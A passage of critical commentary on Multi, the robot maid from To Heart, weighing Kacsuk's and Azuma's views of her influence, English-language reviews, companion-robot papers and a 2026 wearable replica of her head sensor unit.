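Kacsuk proposes instead that Japanese artists had always worked like this. Osamu Tezuka, who created *Astro Boy*, cast the same characters in different roles from one manga to the next, and television animators saved money by reusing drawings of faces and limbs. Perhaps fans in the 1990s were only catching up with what producers already did. Most of Azuma's argument would still hold, because it is mainly about how fans consume characters.

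We can learn little about Multi from this, because Kacsuk compared characters only with others from the same year. A robot maid from 2001 could never count as resembling her. To measure her influence, someone would have to count robot maids before and after 1997 and see which of her traits spread together, which Kacsuk did not attempt. Azuma's ranking therefore remains one well-informed critic's impression.

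English-language reviewers of the anime were much less enthusiastic about her. Santos welcomed her arrival as the part fans had been waiting for, but was cool about her farewell. Sinnott thought her story didn't fit the series and seemed like filler. Publishers Weekly, reviewing the first volume of the manga, complained that Takao "throws a monkey wrench into things" by adding a robot to a cute love triangle. The publisher's blurb for the complete anime, reprinted in The Fandom Post's *To Heart Complete Collection Anime DVD Review* (2020), names Shiho, Serika and Kotone "and more", but doesn't name Multi.

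These reactions are weak evidence against Azuma, who was writing about the game and its Japanese fans. One reader in a 2007 forum thread about Santos's review had been seeing pictures of Multi for years without knowing her name. This is a single anecdote, but it is what we would expect if more people knew her design than her story.

Whether she also influenced people who build companion machines is unknown. *Mikasa* (Ueno, 2026) describes a chatbot companion that draws openly on Japanese fan culture, but the paper doesn't mention Multi. *HATSUKI* (Yang, Al-Sada and colleagues, 2020) presents a humanoid robot modelled on anime figurines, and explains its appearance through *mecha-musume*, a general category of girls with machine parts, rather than any one character. These two papers give no grounds for tracing current products back to Multi or comparing them with her, though they can't rule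 out that some designer or user had her in mind.

The makers of one recent product do name Multi. In September 2026 the brand CTCTYO and the character-goods company Cospa announced a wearable version of the sensor unit on her head, made under the supervision of Aquaplus. The press release, printed in Famitsu's *『ToHeart』HMX-12マルチの頭部センサーユニットが製造・販売決定* (2026), presents the unit as an order CTCTYO has received from Kurusugawa Electronics, so the designers approached it as an industrial component for the HMX-12 rather than a copy of a character's ears. They planned to start selling it at Tokyo Game Show 2026 and had not yet announced a price. In a statement, the makers recall being absorbed in games when *To Heart* was new, with no idea they would one day make products from its world.

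The mass-produced part on order is for the prototype, which was never mass-produced itself, rather than the HM-12. It is also one of the easiest parts of Multi to sell, because it works without her memories or feelings.
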